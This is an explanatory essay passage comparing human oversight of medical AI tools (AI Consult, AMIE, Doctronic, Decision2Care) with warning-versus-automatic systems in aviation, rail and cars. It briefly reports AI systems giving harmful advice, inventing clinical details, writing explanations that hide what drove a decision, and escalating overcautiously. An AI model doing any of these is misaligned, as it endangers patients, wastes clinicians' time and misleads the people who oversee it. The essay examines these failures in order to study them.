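At Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, software recalculates each patient's risk of deterioration every hour, whether from sepsis or another cause, and remote nurses review the high scores. Taj and colleagues report that at 19 hospitals, patients who triggered an alert had a 16% lower risk of dying within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals that had not yet installed the system. That study was not randomised either. Taj and colleagues conclude from their whole review that the benefit of an alert seems to depend on who receives it and what they do about it as much as on the model's accuracy.

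Before switching on an alert, Kshatri would have hospitals define its recipient, the expected response and an escalation pathway, and decide how heavy the alert burden must become before they pause or adjust the system. These requirements also make it much clearer who is accountable. If an icon sits unopened in a list that six people can see, each can reasonably say they thought somebody else was dealing with it. But when the ward nurse has fifteen minutes to respond before the alert goes to a named doctor off the ward, the hospital can find out who did not respond and why.

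The reason will sometimes be that everyone was busy. On the night in the example, the only doctor on call was at a cardiac arrest, and a small hospital may have no remote doctor to ask. The managers who wrote the escalation rule then have to explain why it ended with a person who could not come. They could let the software order the lactate test and the cultures when nobody is available, and perhaps a first dose of antibiotic for patients at high risk of shock. None of the trials described here compared this arrangement with waiting.

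## Three medical AI systems: one warns, one drafts and one renews prescriptions

A sepsis alert looks for one condition, but large language models, the software behind chatbots, can comment on almost any medical note and interview patients, so developers are trying them in ordinary outpatient care. In Nairobi, a program called AI Consult checks clinicians' work and warns them about possible mistakes. Google's research system AMIE interviews the patient and drafts a diagnosis and plan for a doctor to approve. In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing software that should eventually renew prescriptions on its own, although a doctor still approves each one. On Liu and Liu's scale, AI Consult is at A1, while AMIE and Doctronic's software are at A2. Doctronic plans to move its software to A3.

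### AI Consult: a warning the clinician must acknowledge

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, work a fourth year as supervised interns, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. AI Consult is a program in the clinics' electronic records system. When a clinical officer finishes a section of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, it sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

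A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician has to view and acknowledge before continuing. She can then change the plan, which the program checks again, or close the window and leave the plan unchanged. The clinical officer authorises every test and prescription, and the program can't order anything.

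Penda also had to work out when to show the warning. At first it ran the check only when the patient moved on to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope while examining an infant (Michigan Public, 2026). She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says AI Consult helped her, and that on any other day the child "would have just gone home".

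To find out how often this happens, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics between January and April 2025. For the other half, the program stored its warnings without displaying them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table gives the results after an initial month of familiarisation.

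| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Both numbers depend heavily on who was rating, because two doctors reviewing the same visit agreed only somewhat more often than chance on whether it contained an error. The raters saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, which can make the same care look better. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

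### How often clinicians ignored the warnings

At first, the warnings had little effect. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning, which started at 35% to 40% in both groups, although only one group could see the warnings. Managers then coached the clinicians, recruited a "peer champion" at each clinic, and told clinicians how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards.

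This pressure can also push people to accept bad warnings. The panel found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red diagnosis warning, compared with 21% of those that ended on green. It found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended on red, so ranking clinicians by their unresolved warnings counts some sound judgements against them.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians take bad advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had doctors review 1,469 encounters from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to consult an earlier version of the program. In 115 encounters (7.8%), the program gave potentially harmful advice, most often an unsuitable medicine. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice at least partly in 67 of these (58%). Across all encounters, they changed something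 in response to the program only 38% of the time. The follow-up reviews found no patient who came to harm as a result.

### Better notes, but no clear benefit to patients

Korom and colleagues also used Penda's routine phone calls to ask patients how they felt eight days after the visit. Among patients whose clinician had AI Consult, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

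In a later trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the control group.

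After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% *lower* with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI Consult group and 401 to the control group. The trial was also designed to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it was too small to detect anything but a large benefit. Its results make a benefit of that size unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

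As in the earlier study, clinicians wrote better notes when they had the tool. Reviewers were more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Clinicians were about equally likely to prescribe antibiotics appropriately for fever in both groups. Six patients died during the trial, and independent reviewers linked none of the deaths to AI Consult.

A panel of Kenyan family doctors also examined 1,000 red warnings from the trial and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the warnings fully and 57% partly, and rejected the other 23% (232 warnings). Yet the panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. Even if all 232 rejections were unjustified, more than two-thirds of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice. Click counts would not have shown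 this, because clinicians acknowledge a red warning the same way whether they follow all of it or none of it.

### AMIE: a draft that waits for a doctor

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) does much more of the work before a doctor is involved. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a version with "guardrails" that stop it from advising the patient directly.

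1. The patient types answers to AMIE's questions about symptoms and medical history. AMIE must not offer a diagnosis, or recommend a treatment or test for this particular patient. A second program screens each message for such advice and rewrites it if necessary.
2. When AMIE has enough information, it writes a medical note with a likely diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. A doctor opens the case later, on a screen that shows the conversation, the note and the draft message. The doctor can edit any of the drafted text, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

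The patient receives no diagnosis or plan until the doctor signs off, and the doctor is accountable for the decision. Because the interview is already over, one doctor can review cases whenever there is time.

Vedadi and colleagues tested this with actors playing patients in 60 invented scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario with AMIE, with an early-career doctor, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers were also forbidden to give advice. Experienced doctors then reviewed all the cases without knowing who had conducted each interview. They were told to act as if they would be responsible for the patient.

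| Outcome | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| First-choice diagnosis was correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewing doctor sent the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Independent raters approved of the overall result | 68% | 43% | 35% |

The comparison was hardly fair to the doctors, who normally discuss a diagnosis while taking the history and had not been trained to hold back. They also had to work by text chat, which suits a language model. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study, and the paper's declaration of interests lists all the authors as Alphabet employees who may own its stock. The results show that AMIE can do this unusual job well in simulation, but they are far from showing that it is a better clinician.

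Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing one of AMIE's cases than doctors in an earlier study had spent on a complete text consultation. Reviewing AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing cases prepared by a human, probably because AMIE wrote longer notes. Vedadi and colleagues measured how long the doctor worked. In a real clinic, the patient would also wait while the case was in the doctor's queue.

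More surprisingly, the doctors' edits made AMIE's diagnoses worse in 13 of the 60 scenarios and better in only 4. This may be partly because AMIE's diagnoses started out good, so they had more room to get worse, and because the doctors had no training in the task. The doctors did reliably correct details that AMIE had made up, and their edits improved the follow-up plans. Still, if this pattern held in practice, the doctor's signature would make somebody answerable for the diagnosis without making it more accurate.

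Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) have since tested AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, it interviewed 100 people before their urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, in tentative terms, and a doctor watched every conversation live. The doctor was to interrupt if, for example, the patient became very distressed or the conversation seemed likely to cause harm, but this was never necessary. AMIE's list of possibilities included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Raters found its treatment plans about as safe as those of the clinic's staff, but less practical and less cost-effective.

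That is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group and excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Live supervision also takes up a doctor's time for the whole conversation, so the study can't show whether later sign-off is safe or saves time. The American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Google announced a nationwide randomised study with Included Health, a telemedicine company. The results of that study are still to come.

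### Doctronic: renewing prescriptions in Utah

People with long-term conditions often need a doctor to renew a prescription unchanged. They may wait days or weeks for the appointment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. Unlike in septic shock, an hour's delay hardly matters, but going several weeks without blood-pressure tablets might matter.

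In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle says 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States result from people not taking their medicines. He attributes about 30% of the problem to "friction" in getting a prescription. His examples of friction include being unable to afford the drug, which a faster renewal won't fix.

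To use the service, a patient proves their identity and answers a chatbot's questions about their prescriptions and health. The software looks up the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database. The system can then send the renewal to a local pharmacy or, if the request needs more attention, transfer the patient to a doctor at Doctronic's telehealth service, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

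The pilot began in January 2026 and covers 191 common drugs (some reports say 190 or 192), including psychiatric medicines and contraceptives. Renewals last 30, 60 or 90 days. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* lists pain medicines, ADHD drugs and injections among the exclusions. The system is also not allowed to handle controlled substances, start a patient on a new drug or change a treatment plan.

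Human review is supposed to shrink in three phases. In phase one, a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal. In phase two, the company checks 10% of cases, and in phase three it checks a random sample. Accounts differ on how long phase one lasts. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review instead gives a figure of 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would mean 3,000 advance reviews for a dozen classes. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one.

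This makes the case for phase two weaker than it sounds. The wait of days or weeks is for an appointment with the patient's usual doctor, which phase one already makes unnecessary because one of Doctronic's reviewers approves the renewal remotely. If the reviewer answers within an hour, dropping the review would save the patient only that hour. A separate argument for dropping it is that the company would save the cost of the reviewer, which could make the service cheaper and easier to expand.

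### What the Utah results show so far

Before the launch, Doctronic said its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The figures from the first five months are lower. Of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewing 72 and sent 28 to a doctor for further attention. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information about the other six or seven. A second doctor reviewed those, and at least one of the two doctors eventually approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

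The method used to calculate the 97% figure favored the system. A second doctor looked only at the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information that its software had collected, so they might not have noticed if the software had left out a question. The state has started an independent review.

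The first section's inequality gives a rough estimate of when automatic renewal does less harm than delay. If the first doctor's verdict is always right, *p* is 0.91 and *c* is 1, so renewing at once does less harm when the delay harms a suitable patient more than about a tenth as much as an unsuitable renewal harms someone else. With the 97% figure, the threshold falls to about a thirtieth. The harm from delay could exceed either threshold if the alternative is weeks without a necessary drug, but it probably exceeds neither if the alternative is an hour's wait for Doctronic's reviewer.

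Doctors also thought that 31% of the system's escalations were "overly cautious", or about nine of every 100 requests. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, says that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. That would spare some patients a delay but would probably also let through more unsuitable renewals.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in an update to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought typical users faced little risk. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

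### Physicians' objections and Doctronic's insurance

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state made it, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused, pointing out that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. It later set up a joint working group with the board. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

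A renewal appointment can be useful even if the prescription stays the same. For example, a doctor might notice that a patient on blood-pressure tablets is overdue for a kidney test, while a chatbot that relies on the patient's answers and a pharmacy database might not. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether to require access to the patient's existing health record (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The hypothetical allergy case involved a similar problem, because the software ordered a drug without another hospital's records.

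For now, a practitioner authorises a renewal by approving it. Once practitioners stop approving renewals, Doctronic will authorise them through its software, with the state's permission. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system. Patients who are harmed keep their right to sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state bodies that signed the agreement.

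In return, the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Patients can still seek compensation, but the state has set aside one of the usual ways of disciplining whoever was responsible.

*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Doctronic has also obtained malpractice insurance. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that this might be an early sign of technology companies accepting a share of liability. The article does not name the insurer or give the policy's terms. Covering the telehealth doctors who approve renewals is fairly ordinary, but if the policy also covers renewals no doctor has seen, then an insurer has priced the risk of the software's own mistakes.

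### What the records would show

When something goes wrong, the patient's family will want an explanation of what the system or the clinician did. Penda stores the notes it sent to the model, the warnings it received and the clinician's final notes. During the first study, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them. This was early in the study, when red warnings did not appear reliably and Penda was not yet tracking whether clinicians acknowledged them. A clinician who dismissed the warnings would have a lot to explain, but one who never received them would not have met Matthias's knowledge condition, at least as far as the warnings go.

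Tracking acknowledgements partly closes that gap. A reviewer would still need to know why the clinician left a warning unresolved, because the clinician may have disagreed with it for a good reason or closed the window without reading it.

AMIE's records would be better for tracing an error, since Vedadi and colleagues kept the conversation and the note as it stood before and after the doctor's edits. In one simulated case, AMIE overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer could compare the conversation with both versions of the note to see where the symptom was lost and whether the doctor put it back. The doctor's signature would not show whether they had read the conversation.

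Doctronic's agreement requires monthly reports that give the numbers of renewals approved and refused, how often doctors agreed, any complaints or known harm to patients, and a random sample of excerpts. Those reports would help the state notice if the system was making too many mistakes. But to explain one patient's renewal, an investigator would need that patient's answers, the pharmacy record, the rules the software applied and the name of any doctor who approved it.

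Even a complete transcript may not show why a language model made a decision, because the model can write a plausible reason that leaves out the findings that led to it. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes Decision2Care, a design for emergency and intensive care that is meant to avoid this problem. Its model answers a series of narrow questions by giving a probability for every option, without writing explanations, and a separate program applies fixed rules to the answers. For example, the program orders a test if the probability that the patient needs it reaches 0.5. The system chooses drugs in the same way. It logs each question, the patient data available at that point, all the probabilities and the rule.

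In one case, the model put the probability of an inflamed gallbladder at 0.89 based on the patient's history, although surgeons had already removed the gallbladder. It gave the correct diagnosis, a blood clot in the lung, a probability of only 0.05, which rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. A reviewer can follow these changes, and can also remove a result and rerun the case to see whether the decision changes. When Bao and colleagues removed two blood tests from the records of patients with pancreatitis, the model's accuracy for that disease fell by 54 percentage points, so it had been relying on those tests.

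Decision2Care correctly diagnosed 86.5% of 546 past emergency admissions, taking about two seconds for each. In four cases it gave a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, and Bao and colleagues traced each mistake to a single imaging report. The test used only old records, and no clinician has yet had to defend a treatment decision with such a log.

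## Collision avoidance in aircraft, trains and cars: from warning to automatic action

None of the sepsis trials compared waiting for a doctor with treating automatically. Transport offers that kind of comparison, because aircraft, trains and cars have for years carried both systems that warn the operator and systems that act automatically, and officials count the crashes. Most of these systems are conventional automation that follows fixed rules for when to sound a horn or apply a brake, though many automatic brakes in cars now use trained image recognition to detect pedestrians. The record is therefore a good guide to what happens when a machine that used to warn people starts acting for them, but it is of little help in predicting how a language model might go wrong.

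### How TCAS gives two crews matching instructions

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sits in the aircraft and works independently of controllers on the ground.

1. About once a second, it sends a radio query to nearby aircraft. Their replies include their altitude, and the time a reply takes to arrive gives the distance. From a series of replies, the computer estimates how many seconds remain until the two aircraft are closest.
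2. If that time falls below a threshold, the crew hears "traffic, traffic". They look for the other aircraft but don't manoeuvre yet.
3. If the aircraft keep converging, the crew receives a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend at a certain rate. The two computers exchange messages first, so that one crew gets "climb" and the other gets "descend".
4. A pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand. If the gap isn't opening fast enough, the system strengthens the instruction or reverses it.

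TCAS is A1 on Liu and Liu's scale, since the software recommends an action and a person carries it out. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, notes in a presentation that TCAS sometimes gives unnecessary alerts, and that obeying one can take an aircraft away from the altitude its controller assigned. But unlike a sepsis alert, TCAS advises each crew on the assumption that the other will follow the advice it receives.

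### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. They were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, in airspace that the Swiss company Skyguide controlled from Zurich.

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, describes how few safeguards remained between the two aircraft. One controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a night-time habit that Skyguide's management had tolerated for years. He was covering two workstations and guiding a delayed Airbus to land at another airport. Technicians were working on the radar system, which removed the visual collision warning from his screen, and he didn't know it was missing.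 The work had also cut off the main telephone lines to neighbouring control centres. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through.

| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic". |
| 43 | The controller notices the conflict and starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend. |
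| 36 | The Tupolev starts down. At the same moment its crew receives "climb" from TCAS, and the Boeing crew receives "descend". |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot, who has no official duties on this flight, points out that TCAS is calling for a climb. The captain answers that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, then describes the other aircraft as being on the right. It is on the left. |
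| 22 | The Boeing crew receives "increase descent". |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent by radio. The controller doesn't hear it, because the Airbus is calling him on another frequency. |
| 8 | The Tupolev crew receives "increase climb". The copilot objects again. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

All 71 people died.

The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source, whether the controller or TCAS. The Tupolev had lost about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev had climbed while the Boeing descended, the gap would have been even wider. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in the same way, with one crew following the controller and the other following TCAS.

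BFU listed the Tupolev's descent against TCAS as an immediate cause, but the captain had about half a minute to choose between two conflicting instructions and no clear rule for doing so. His airline's operations manual described air traffic control as having the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. None of the crew had practised with TCAS in a simulator, because the simulators didn't have it.

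### Which instruction prevails, and who answered for the crash

Three months after the collision, BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller told them. Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, written for pilots, notes that American-trained crews already followed TCAS over controllers and that ICAO now agrees. The current rule requires pilots to respond to a resolution advisory immediately, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and forbids them from ever manoeuvring in the opposite direction.

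Under ICAO's procedures, a controller stops trying to direct an aircraft once its pilot reports a resolution advisory. Until the manoeuvre is over, the controller is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others that the manoeuvre affects. This avoids the problem that *The Clinician's Veto* warned about in medicine, where a person who has lost control remains liable.

The rule makes TCAS hard to place on Liu and Liu's scale. The pilot still moves the controls but has been told in advance to follow the machine's recommendation, rather like the nurse who hangs the antibiotic bag at A3. Airbus has since built autopilots that can fly the manoeuvre themselves.

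The case for obeying TCAS, even if it is sometimes wrong, is that each crew can then predict what the other will do. This requires clearly worded instructions. *TCAS II version 7.1* reports many cases in which pilots who received the previous version's instruction, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. The FAA explains in a booklet that the new version replaced this with "level off, level off". The new version also improved the software's ability to reverse an instruction when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending, as they were over Überlingen.

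BFU's job was to prevent accidents, and it stated in its report that it was not assigning blame or liability. Others did, and they held different parties responsible. In February 2004, three months before BFU published its findings, a man whose wife and two children had died in the crash killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three of those convicted, all managers, received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth was fined. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly. A German court had meanwhile ruled that Germany must compensate the Tupolev's airline, because the state could not lawfully hand control of its airspace to a Swiss company. Germany appealed,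 and the two sides later settled.

The controller is a good example of Elish's moral crumple zone. He made a serious mistake, but other people had decided that he would work alone, with no visual alarm and no working telephone.

### The F-16: waiting until the last moment

TCAS cannot help an unconscious pilot. Hard turns in a fighter jet can drain the blood from a pilot's brain, and other pilots become disoriented or concentrate so hard on a target that they forget the ground. This can lead to what the US Air Force calls controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground. Between 1992 and 2004, F-16s had 34 such crashes, which killed 24 people, according to DefenceTalk.

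The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over a jet's controls. Its computer stores a terrain map and continually calculates the path the jet would follow if it began an emergency recovery at that moment. When that path is about to stop clearing the ground by a set margin, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard, and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, though Defence Blog notes that there is an override.

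The system's designers ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing a crash third. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so a system that pulled up early would interfere with their attacks, and they would switch it off.

Waiting until the last moment also cuts false alarms. A pilot who is awake and can see the ground will normally have pulled up by then, so nearly all those who haven't are in trouble. In the sepsis formula, waiting increases *p*, the chance that the alarm is true. The delay does almost no harm, because a jet that clears the ground by a small margin is still undamaged.

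Fighter Sweep describes a student pilot whose jet was diving at 652 knots when the system began to recover it at 8,760 feet. Just under 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and full recovery. Edwards AFB, where the Air Force tested the system, reports that an allied trainee who had passed out in flight later visited the test team with his instructor.

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system saved two pilots within four months, while two other F-16 pilots died in ground crashes that November and December. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, and a "save" is a judgement about what would have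 happened otherwise. That judgement is fairly safe when the pilot was unconscious in a dive. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of ground crashes is harder to check.

### British trains: from a horn to a brake

For decades, British train drivers relied on the Automatic Warning System (AWS). As a train approaches a green signal, a bell or similar tone sounds in the cab. For any other signal, a horn sounds, and the brakes come on unless the driver presses a button within a few seconds. Once the driver presses it, the horn stops, a yellow and black disc appears as a reminder, and the train carries on.

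AWS therefore acts only when the driver fails to respond. That is useful if the driver has collapsed, but pressing a button doesn't show that the driver has looked at the signal. The same horn also sounds for both red signals and yellow ones, which mean slow down. On a busy line, a driver may correctly cancel one horn after another at yellow signals until pressing the button becomes automatic. Penda's red warnings have the same weakness, since a clinician can acknowledge one without reading it.

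On 5 October 1999, a commuter train leaving London's Paddington station passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and ran almost head-on into an express, killing 31 people, including both drivers. The commuter train's driver, who had qualified two weeks earlier, had pressed a button to cancel the warning horn at the red signal. After that, nothing on the train would stop it automatically. The public inquiry had no doubt that he believed the signal allowed him to proceed. The signal was hard to see, and low sun was shining on it that morning. Other drivers had passed it at red eight times in the previous six years.

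Courts later fined his employer, Thames Trains, £2 million, and Network Rail, which had taken over the track, £4 million. Eight earlier incidents were on record, so it would have been hard to blame the ninth on him alone.

Drivers kept cancelling the horn out of habit. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2008) investigated a train that passed a red signal near Didcot in 2007. It concluded that the driver had probably expected the preceding yellow signal to clear, lost concentration, and cancelled two warnings in quick succession without checking the yellow signal.

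The newer Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) applies the brakes without requiring the driver to confirm anything. According to Network Rail, it uses two pairs of electronic loops on the track, which switch on when the signal is red. The first pair lies some distance before the signal. A timer on the train measures how long the train takes to travel between the loops, and the brakes come on if the train is going too fast to stop. The second pair is closer to the signal, and its loops are so close together that a train moving at any speed triggers the brakes.

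*The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (Train Protection Strategy Group, 2015) explains that the railway developed TPWS after British Rail decided in 1994 not to fit Automatic Train Protection across the network. Automatic Train Protection is more capable because it monitors a train's speed throughout the journey. After the Ladbroke Grove crash, the railway sped up the installation of TPWS and finished in 2003, with loops at about 13,000 signals, or 42% of the total. *Train Protection Systems* (Office of Rail and Road, 2024) says the law forbids companies to run trains on most lines without a protection system in service, and requires them to install the more capable kind unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A driver may override the braking only with authority to pass the signal.

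Some drivers overrode the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) without authority, which the industry calls "reset and continue". At Purley in 2006, a freight train driver mistook a neighbouring track's green signal for his own and passed a red one. TPWS stopped the train. He should then have called the signaller, but RAIB (2007) found that he reset the system and drove on. To make this less likely, new trains have clearer indicator lights that show the driver why the brakes came on.

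Drivers still pass red signals despite TPWS. They did so 291 times in 2014 and 306 times in the year to March 2025, according to RSSB, the rail industry's safety body. But RSSB's measure of the resulting risk was 52% of its 2006 level, because a train that stops soon after a red signal usually hits nothing. The biggest fall came between 2003 and 2008. The Train Protection Strategy Group attributes it partly to TPWS and partly to the withdrawal of older carriages and a general effort to reduce these mistakes.

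Stopping isn't always safe either, because a train that brakes to avoid one danger can be hit if nothing stops the train behind it. In June 2026, a passenger train near Elstow in Bedfordshire passed a red signal at 58 mph and hit a stationary train. The driver died and more than 160 passengers were hurt. White reports in *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire* that the stationary train had stopped unexpectedly after an emergency brake application. Investigators are still examining why the second train passed the signal, but Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Bedford train crash report highlights technical faults and missed warnings* that their interim findings include alarms that people didn't recognise.

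### Cars: what braking adds to a warning

Cars allow the most direct comparison between warnings and automatic action, because manufacturers have sold similar models with only a forward collision warning and with both the warning and automatic emergency braking.

The difference between a warning and automatic braking might be large because drivers take time to react. A car travelling at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres a second. With firm braking, at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in *v*²/2*a*, or about 11 metres. A driver who takes one second to react to a warning needs another 13 metres, so about 25 in all. If the warning sounds 20 metres from a stationary car, the driver will still hit it at about 19 mph. An automatic system could start braking 12 metres away and still stop in time.

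The designer could make the warning sound earlier, but then it would sound for many cars that were about to move off or that the driver was about to steer around. A warning system has to predict a collision further ahead than an automatic brake does, so it will be wrong more often. Acting automatically can reduce false alarms because the machine can wait longer, which is the F-16's last-moment principle on a smaller scale.

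In a 2017 study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, compared how often cars with and without the systems ran into the vehicle ahead, using police-reported crash rates.

| Equipment | Fewer rear-end crashes | Fewer rear-end crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 27% | 20% |
| Warning and automatic braking | 50% | 56% |

Of every 100 rear-end crashes that would happen without a warning system or automatic braking, 73 would remain with the warning alone and 50 with both. Automatic braking therefore seems to prevent nearly a third of the crashes that remain with a warning, and 45% of those with injuries. Even when braking fails to prevent a crash, it can help by reducing the speed of impact. The comparison is not randomised. Buyers who pay for safety equipment may drive more carefully, and the two groups contain different car models.

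A much larger study supports this. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) is by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator. WardsAuto reports that the researchers linked data on 98 million vehicles to police crash records from 16 states, and that automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 49%. An earlier PARTS analysis found that a warning alone reduced them by 16%. Automatic braking has also improved, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*, which gives a reduction of 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023. PARTS's follow-up, *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, reports up to 60% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

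The results for pedestrians are much weaker. Versions of the system designed to detect people reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%, but MITRE notes that this was the first time PARTS had found a statistically significant effect of that kind. A pedestrian is smaller than a car, can step out from behind a van, and may change direction at any moment.

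### False braking and the American rule

Automatic brakes sometimes come on when nothing is in the way. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of such braking, and later expanded it to about 3 million. Complaints are a poor way to estimate how often this happens, since most drivers who experience it never file one. A car that brakes suddenly on a motorway can also be hit from behind, the type of crash the system is meant to prevent.

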